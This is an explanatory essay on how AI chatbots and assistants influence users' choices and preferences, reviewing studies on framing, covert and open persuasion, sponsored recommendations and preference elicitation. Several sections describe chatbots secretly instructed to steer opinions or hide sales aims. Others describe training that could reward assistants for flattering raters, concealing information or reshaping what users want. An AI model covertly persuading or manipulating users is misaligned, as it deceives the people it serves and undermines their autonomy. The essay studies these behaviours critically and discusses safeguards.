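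The user's new answer doesn't reveal which of these happened. Someone who now says "I'll move" may have heard an open argument, a disguised one or a chance remark. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

- Is there a target position, which the chatbot or the people instructing it want the user to reach?
- Does the user know about that aim?
- Does the influence work through reasons the user can assess?
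- Would the user accept the influence on learning of it?

Explicit persuasion can be compared with a chatbot's framing and social cues by what each targets, whether it is disclosed, what reasons it gives, and whether the user accepts it. One of these doesn't determine the others. For example, the reasons can be excellent or terrible whether or not the attempt to persuade is disclosed.

### Sorting five cases

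| What the chatbot does | Target position? | Aim disclosed? | Reasons the user can assess? | Accepted on learning of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues openly for moving | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually, since the user already knows |
| Poses as neutral, under instructions to favour moving | Yes | No | Sometimes | Often not |
| Calls staying "turning down a promotion" | Not necessarily | No aim to disclose, unless someone chose the wording for its effect | Only in part | Depends on whether the other wording changes the choice back |
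| Reports that the partner would hate to move | Not necessarily | As for the frame | Yes, if the user can check the report | Usually, if the report is accurate |
| Discusses the decision without taking sides | No | No aim to disclose | In part | Unknown |

Framing is the hardest influence to distinguish from explicit persuasion. Suppose a user is deciding whether to move for a promotion, and a chatbot describes staying as "turning down a promotion". The description is accurate but adds no new facts, so if the user changes their choice, they can't point to a fact that changed it. But the wording may also remind them that they care about promotion, which is a reason they can assess. One check is to describe staying as "keeping the life you have built together" instead. If the user still prefers to move, they have a reason that doesn't depend on the wording. If they go back to preferring to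 stay, the wording was probably the main influence on their choice.

A true report of what a third party wants gives the user a reason they can examine. If the chatbot made up the partner's wish to keep the user from moving, the report is covert persuasion, even though the user reads the same sentence either way.

The neutral conversation has no target, so it isn't persuasion. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, it still shifted participants briefly towards personal values. We don't know whether users would accept such a shift, because nobody seems to have told participants about theirs and asked.

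### Manipulation and the frame-free reply

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate. On their account, coercion leaves a person only one reasonable option, while manipulation is intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they realise they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

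Some other philosophers define manipulation as any influence that bypasses rational thought, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. If a chatbot openly tries to guilt a user out of moving by saying it would break their partner's heart, it may be manipulating them on the first view. Susser and colleagues would say that it isn't, strictly speaking, because a person who recognises an influence can take it into account. They suspect that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones.

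A nudge steers people by changing how options appear, without removing any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, argue that whoever arranges a choice can't avoid influencing it. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well put the healthy food there. Chatbots can't avoid influencing choices either, because every way of presenting options frames them.

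This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a chatbot have no influence, but a weaker defence of any particular frame. Some food must be at eye level, but that doesn't explain why it should be the food with the highest profit margin. A chatbot could also vary the order of the options at random, or describe the £8,000 difference in pay both as a gain from moving and as a loss from staying. Both methods make it less likely that one frame determines the user's choice, though neither removes framing.

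Susser and colleagues judge each nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. The cafeteria layout is plausibly manipulative, since it works best when nobody notices it. They add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does enough good. In a longer article, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), they argue that people may tolerate some outside influence when they shop but should want less of it in politics.

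Their definition requires intention, so a frame that a chatbot picked up from its training data, without anyone choosing it, does not count as manipulation. That seems right as a judgement of blame, but the user is affected just as much. The frame may also become intentional later, for example if a company finds that its chatbot's upbeat descriptions of new jobs bring in recruitment advertising and keeps them for that reason.

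*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects that they equate manipulation with a loss of autonomy. A person can fall for a manipulative influence and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. On this view, a chatbot's hidden aim is grounds for complaint, but it doesn't settle whether the user's final choice was their own.

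### What makes an open argument work

The largest study of chatbots arguing for a side suggests they persuade mainly by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing, which ties a position to values the listener already holds, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

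Explicit persuasion gives users reasons, but they can't always assess them. When instructed to use facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so nobody could have checked most of the claims. Under this instruction, 62 percent of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Still, a user who is given 25 claims is influenced by the amount of evidence as well as by their judgment of it.

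A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the change the conversation had originally caused. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such conversations outside a study.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. A more careful company might have its chatbot wait until such claims fit the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

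The researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). It was to do this in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction. About four-fifths of each group answered the final survey. During the survey, about 510 people from one of the two groups without the instruction had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and the other respondents chatted about autumn.

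The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by about 1, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

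The first obstacle for Velez and colleagues was getting basic income into the conversation. They had chosen the topic because it relates to jobs, money and automation, and they expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it.

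Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats suggested few, but their opinions did not change more. The remarks were also short, with the sentences that named basic income totaling about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

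The tenfold difference between the two methods partly reflects timing. People answered the questions about basic income immediately before and after the open conversation, when its arguments were fresh and its purpose was obvious, so demand effects could have increased the measured effect. The stealth group might have last encountered the subject weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was about 0.10, but these people weren't randomly selected. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. If it faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

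Compared with the control group, the stealth group was slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. A company that pushed users harder might change more minds, but it would probably lose more users.

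The experiment tested only a restrained instruction, and a company could go further. Training a model to persuade, for example, might work better than instructing it to. On the other hand, the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so they would expect a smaller effect on most political questions.

### A frame doesn't have to wait for an opening

A chatbot's framing is part of the answer the user asked for, whereas the stealth persuader had to bring its subject into conversations about something else. If a chatbot habitually describes new jobs as opportunities, everyone who asks about a new job gets that description and has no reason to find the subject out of place. The stealth persuader's results therefore don't show that subtle influence from chatbots is generally negligible.

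Personal decisions may also come up more often than political ones. On the platform, 4.5 percent of conversations were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3 percent about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion. The average person in the stealth group had about 65 conversations, so at that rate only about three would have been on money or work. But the chatbot could use the same frame throughout all three, whereas it argued its side of basic income in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person, usually in passing.

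A side experiment on the same platform comes closer to testing this. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, keep the framing on benefits and not volunteer any harms. For the other half, it gave both sides. The first group's opinions were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media while the instructions were in force, 0.101 three weeks later, and about 0.03 nine weeks later, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't preregistered this experiment.

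The answers suggest that the chatbot's omissions mattered. People who had heard only about benefits were less inclined to agree that heavy social media use harms young people, or that scientists consider social media harmful. They were hardly more inclined to agree that it keeps friends and families connected, perhaps because most people already think so. The change in their belief about scientists also faded more slowly than the overall shift, and the belief was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks later.

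Like the defence spending chatbots in Wise and colleagues' study, this chatbot combined slanted framing with arguing for a position, so this still isn't a test of framing alone. No long experiment has yet checked what one group of people chose after a chatbot used the same frame in every answer about a decision they had raised themselves, without promoting a particular choice. The 0.034 is a good estimate of the effect of an occasional hidden argument, but weak evidence about the effect of a habitual way of describing things.

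Habitual slants may also be harder to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect covert persuasion by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and looking for more politicised answers. That works best when a company changes the chatbot's instructions. A frame present since the model's release would look the same in every audit, so an auditor would need some idea of a fair description to compare it with.

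### Arguing people towards the other side

Hidden persuasion seems to have a larger effect when the chatbot has a whole conversation in which to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the person talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's rating by discussing the act. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

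Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Among the 47 people who also answered two weeks later, ratings that began high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 at follow-up. Only 26 of them had any ratings below 5 that the chatbot tried to raise, and those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed stayed at about 5.5.

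Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale and beyond, and unusually high or low first answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The control ratings can't rule this out because they mixed high and low answers, so the average could stay the same even if the high ones fell and the low ones rose.

The study's main index of persuasion has the same problem. It divides each change by the first rating. For the discussed acts, movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, whether up or down. For the control acts, only upward movement does. Suppose one rating falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 3 to 4:

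- Discussed acts: (1/8 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.23
- Control acts: (−1/8 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.10

The movements are identical, but the index makes the chatbot look more than twice as influential as no persuasion at all.

Teng and colleagues considered whether regression to the mean could explain the changes in ratings. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. Two weeks later, the control ratings that began above 5 had also fallen (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. But the ratings the chatbot had lowered didn't fall significantly further over those two weeks, which they take to mean that the persuasion lasted.

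The first part of the reply is fairly convincing, but it leaves one gap. People who spent five minutes discussing cats and dogs can repeat the number they gave before, while people who spent that time discussing the manager are more likely to reconsider and give a fresh answer, and fresh answers regress toward the mean. A neutral conversation about the same act would have been a better control.

The second part is weaker. The researchers compared only how ratings changed after the conversation. To show that the effect lasted, they would need to compare the change from first rating to follow-up with the same change in control ratings that started equally high. If the control ratings fell as far in two weeks as the targeted ratings fell in five minutes, both would end up at the same level, and there would be no lasting effect. The claim that the effect grew stronger has even less support, because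 the ratings at follow-up didn't differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

It is also unclear whether participants were unaware of the chatbot's aim. They rated the persuasive and unrelated conversations as equally likeable and convincing, but this doesn't show that they failed to notice it. Velez and colleagues asked people directly whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and some could tell.

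The chatbot in this study hid its target, so this counts as covert persuasion. Yet it was instructed to raise considerations such as motives, pressure and foreseeable harm, all of which a person can weigh. Some participants may have changed their rating for reasons they would still endorse after learning about the instructions, but nobody asked them whether they would.

### Sponsored books, and what people kept

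Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did reveal the aim and then let people reconsider. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books each person saw were randomly designated "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

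Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
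| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Shopping for books through a chatbot made little difference to what people chose unless the chatbot was promoting particular books. When it was, most people chose one of them. The stealth persuader in Velez and colleagues' experiment had to wait for a chance to persuade, but this chatbot could try to steer people with every recommendation because they had come to it for a book.

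Much of the steering was framing and selection. The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the best predictors of successful steering were adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics, but they illustrate why wording alone can't show whether a chatbot is steering users toward a particular choice. A lukewarm sentence about a novel could be an honest opinion, a habit of the model or part of a sales strategy.

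Warning people and labelling the sponsored books protected them less than one might expect. The share who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance, although the interval allows for a reduction of as much as 15 points. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks later, with newly recruited people. When the chatbot hid its aim, it was less persuasive because it had to hold back, but its influence was harder to notice. When asked which books it had favoured, people in that group answered correctly less than 10 percent of the time, counting those who noticed no favouritism as incorrect.

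Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created real conviction, because people who had talked to a persuasive one kept their books as often as anyone else, and most who kept them still did so after learning about the sponsorship. In the group with the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 152 of 404 people kept their book at first. After learning about the sponsorship, 26 of those 152 (17 percent) gave it up, while 5 others decided to keep theirs. In the search group, 10 of 133 (about 8 percent) gave theirs up.

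The 17 percent probably understates how many people objected. Some of the 152 had picked an unsponsored book, so the explanation gave them little reason to drop it. If sponsored and unsponsored books were equally likely to be kept at first, about 93 of the 152 had a sponsored one. If all 26 who changed their minds were in that group, 28 percent of the group changed their minds.

Keeping the book is also a poor sign that someone accepts the influence, because they may resent the sales pitch and still want to read the novel. People didn't value the books very highly to begin with, since more than 60 percent in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost about $7 on average. A more direct test would explain the sponsorship, show people the same books again with neutral descriptions, and let them choose again. Those who picked the same book would be endorsing the choice, and the researchers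 could ask them separately what they thought of the way they had first made it.

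## Assistants that have to ask people what they want

The persuasive chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had particular books to sell. An assistant with nothing to sell still has to find out what its user wants, and the way it asks can change the answer. It may then act on a preference that its own question helped to create.

### From a question to a record and back

Suppose someone has an assistant look for jobs for them over several weeks. Their exchanges can form a loop:

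1. Ask: the assistant needs to know whether the user would move to another city.
2. Frame: it has to choose some wording, and writes "Are you open to opportunities elsewhere?"
3. Answer: the user hasn't thought about it much and types "I guess so, for the right job."
4. Store: the assistant saves "willing to relocate".
5. Act: it searches the whole country, and most of the vacancies it finds are in other cities.
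6. Ask again: a week later, it asks which of those cities the user likes best.

The last question presupposes that the user wants to move, which they only hinted at. If they name a city, the assistant has new evidence that they want to move, but its own wording, summary and search all influenced the answer.

Storing an answer can also make a brief influence last. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in value priorities that had disappeared by the next task, but an answer saved during the conversation would still be on file months later. Suppose 50 percent of users would agree to relocate under one wording and 60 percent under another. Then at least ten of every 100 users' records depend on the wording, as does every search based on those records.

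Some assistants press people to decide. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or by answering much the same questions in a survey form. The chatbot regularly asked people to settle on a goal or a next step. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people answered 1,145 of these requests, but about 15 percent of the answers weren't decisions. Some people wanted to combine the options, and others didn't know. The chatbot almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then produced a decision. These decisions were more hesitant, averaging 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with about 4.3 for other decisions. An assistant that stored only the chosen option would have no record of that hesitation.

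The chatbot group ended the trial slightly more doubtful about their career plans than the survey group. Within the chatbot group, people who had received more requests to decide reported more doubt. The requests may not have caused the doubt, because indecisive people naturally received more of them.

An assistant that asks questions can also make people check the result less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Two of the three replies each person received broke a stated requirement, such as the delivery deadline for the lock.

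People who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They also accepted more replies unchanged (60 versus 46 percent). Some of this increase is reasonable, because the replies suited them better. But they also accepted more of the faulty replies (52 versus 39 percent). They accepted 60 percent of faulty replies when the fault concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it didn't.

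The replies always respected the preferences people had just stated, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice if the assistant recorded a preference wrongly. If they didn't, the assistant could mistake their acceptance for confirmation and keep the error.

A conversation doesn't always affect the decision, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants discussed a real donation with an AI, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

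### Earlier and later preferences

Satisfying a user's preferences is an ambiguous goal if those preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both her earlier preference and her present one.

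The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied with a situation that might have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which a system takes an action at each step and a fixed reward function scores it. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

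In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them turns him into someone who does. He scores the first one −100 and each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total for showing him three in a row depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose evaluation counts | Total for three conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step (real-time reward) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
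| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

An assistant that maximises real-time or final reward would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while one that maximises initial reward would leave him alone, even though each total measures how well the assistant satisfies his preferences.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods most resemble the versions that favour influencing people. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time version, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings resemble the final version, because people rate a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore score better by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

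Relying on initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them, and steer him back if his views start to change. Updating its record of his preferences may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same. Satisfying someone's initial preferences can even mean changing what they want. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant maximising his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

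Limiting how far ahead an assistant plans rules out slow campaigns to change a user's mind, but it doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that considers only the next response may prefer clickbait, whose harms come later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or leaves the assistant unable to do much. The most cautious of their own proposals allows only behaviour that is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every version of the person who could result must consider it at least as good as having no help from the assistant. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. For the job seeker, a search that covers both their city and others might meet it, since it could serve them whether or not they come to want a move.

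The scores alone don't determine the right answer, even though Bob's story makes it look obvious. The same scores could describe someone who dreads his first exercise class and loves the later ones. Deciding whether the influence is welcome requires a judgement about exercise and conspiracy theories that can't be derived from the model.

The examples are deliberately simple. They show that training could reward influence, but not that any particular assistant has learned to seek it. An assistant can also influence people without such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed without the system, so an accidental effect of the word "opportunities" would count.

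### Helping someone work out what they want

A rule that often recommends doing nothing is of little use to people who want help because they don't yet know what they want. Slovic argues that people construct many of their preferences as they decide. If so, an assistant that only asks questions may get no answer or a hasty one.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of first-time buyers of hiking boots, who can't say how deep they want the ridges on the sole if they don't know that the depth affects which terrain they can safely walk on. The paper borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need examples to form a preference about an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation to form one about a "credence" feature,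 such as fabric when both options are unfamiliar.

Researchers in one study asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. These figures count any preference people stated, so they don't show whether different examples would have led to different preferences.

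Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real person's history and has a target, the last item that person bought or rated highly. At first, the shopper knows only a few of the preferences that point to the target. An assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed so far, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

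Among the five models tested, the highest accuracy was 56 percent for clothes, achieved by GPT-5.2, 46 percent for films and 20 percent for books. At least for the stronger models, the main difficulty was learning the shopper's preferences rather than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 percent when it had all the preferences from the start, but 27.6 percent when it had to learn them through conversation.

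On average, no model brought out more than 54 percent of the shoppers' preferences in any category. The models asked many questions but typically explained nothing, and they often described items using features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent. Stronger models released since then may do better.

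CoShop measures whether an assistant helps too little, but it can't detect whether the assistant steers what shoppers want. Its simulated shoppers only form preferences that match the target, and those preferences never change afterwards. In effect, each shopper has the "master list" that Slovic doubts people have, and the assistant only reveals it. A real person might come to want a bulky sweater because the assistant showed them three, and would have wanted a thin one if it had shown them three thin ones. An assistant could score well on CoShop and still steer real shoppers in this way.

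An assistant can also help people form preferences without pressing them for a decision. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people preferred questions about general attributes early in a conversation and about specific items later, once their preferences were clearer. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting requests for a decision and accepting when someone declines to make one. The job-search assistant could explain how moving would affect rent and travel, store "undecided" for now, and ask again after the user has thought about it.

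### Deliberation as a standard

If some influence is welcome, developers need a way to tell good influence from bad. One proposal is to compare a chatbot's influence with a process that many people consider fair, such as a deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views on policies, read balanced briefing material, discuss the policies in small groups, question experts with competing views and then state their own views again. People who disagree about the policies may still agree that this is a reasonable way to change one's mind.

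*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including one to give every adult $1,000 a month. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated some of the proposals, talked to one of six AI models, and then rated the same proposals again. About three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

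Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot discussions. This held for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and about rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern, but it was only about a third as large, so the researchers could have missed one. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

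The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but barely changed in the chatbot discussions. Individual views spread out slightly after these discussions, though not clearly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

The benchmark mainly checks whether average opinions move in the same direction. A chatbot that covertly argued for whichever side gains support in deliberation would do well on it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could produce similar changes in a very different way, and advise against training models to match the polls. Personal decisions also have no equivalent poll, since polling citizens can't establish whether a particular person should move for a job. Researchers could instead compare what people decide after talking to an assistant with what they decide after talking to friends or a careers adviser.

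### Safeguards

Warning users about an assistant's influence seems to do little to reduce it. Warnings didn't stop biased writing assistants from influencing users, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for flattering chatbots. Other safeguards would change how the assistant asks about preferences, records them and acts on them. Researchers have tested parts of some of these safeguards, but no published experiment appears to have tested them in an assistant that stores people's preferences and acts on them over time.

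An assistant could record what the user wants before discussing it. This alone offers limited protection, because participants in many of the before-and-after experiments stated their view first and still changed it. But the record lets the user see that their answer has changed and ask why.

Forming a view independently may help more. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when people read them first. When people had already read other customers' reviews, the summary often didn't change their opinion. Those people also had more information, so their prior opinion may not be what protected them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) had a person and an AI judge each case independently, then used a tiebreaker to settle any disagreement. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but the study used questions with correct answers.

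In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had people write an essay on the four-day working week. For one group, the chatbot wouldn't write text until they had stated a position and given a reason for it. Another group had to wait equally long, whatever they had written. People who had to take a position sent the chatbot more prompts. Afterwards, they evaluated AI-written passages faster and were no less accurate at finding errors. The experiment measured effort and evaluation, so it doesn't show whether taking a position first makes people's opinions harder to shift.

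Asking again later can reveal an influence that has faded, but the user won't necessarily return to their original answer. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the moral ratings were still different two weeks later, although regression to the mean may explain much of the difference. A later question is more informative if it doesn't repeat the stored answer. "Would you consider moving?" gives the job seeker a better chance to reconsider than "Are you still willing to relocate?"

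The order of options may make little difference to people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a product's position changed human shoppers' choices by 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Position had a much larger effect on some AI models that chose on a shopper's behalf. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to choose it. These are old models, but the result suggests that order can distort the assistant's action as well as the user's answer. Distortion in the assistant's action is easier to detect because the assistant can repeat the choice in a separate session with the order reversed, whereas a person would remember their first answer. If the assistant's two choices differ, it can consult the user.

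Finally, an assistant that reports what someone else wants could name its source or say that it is guessing. Nobody appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from earlier research, cited by Zheng and colleagues, in which sources helped people reject incorrect AI answers. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, people opened a source for fewer than half of the replies, so the assistant should probably name the source in the sentence itself instead of putting it behind a link.
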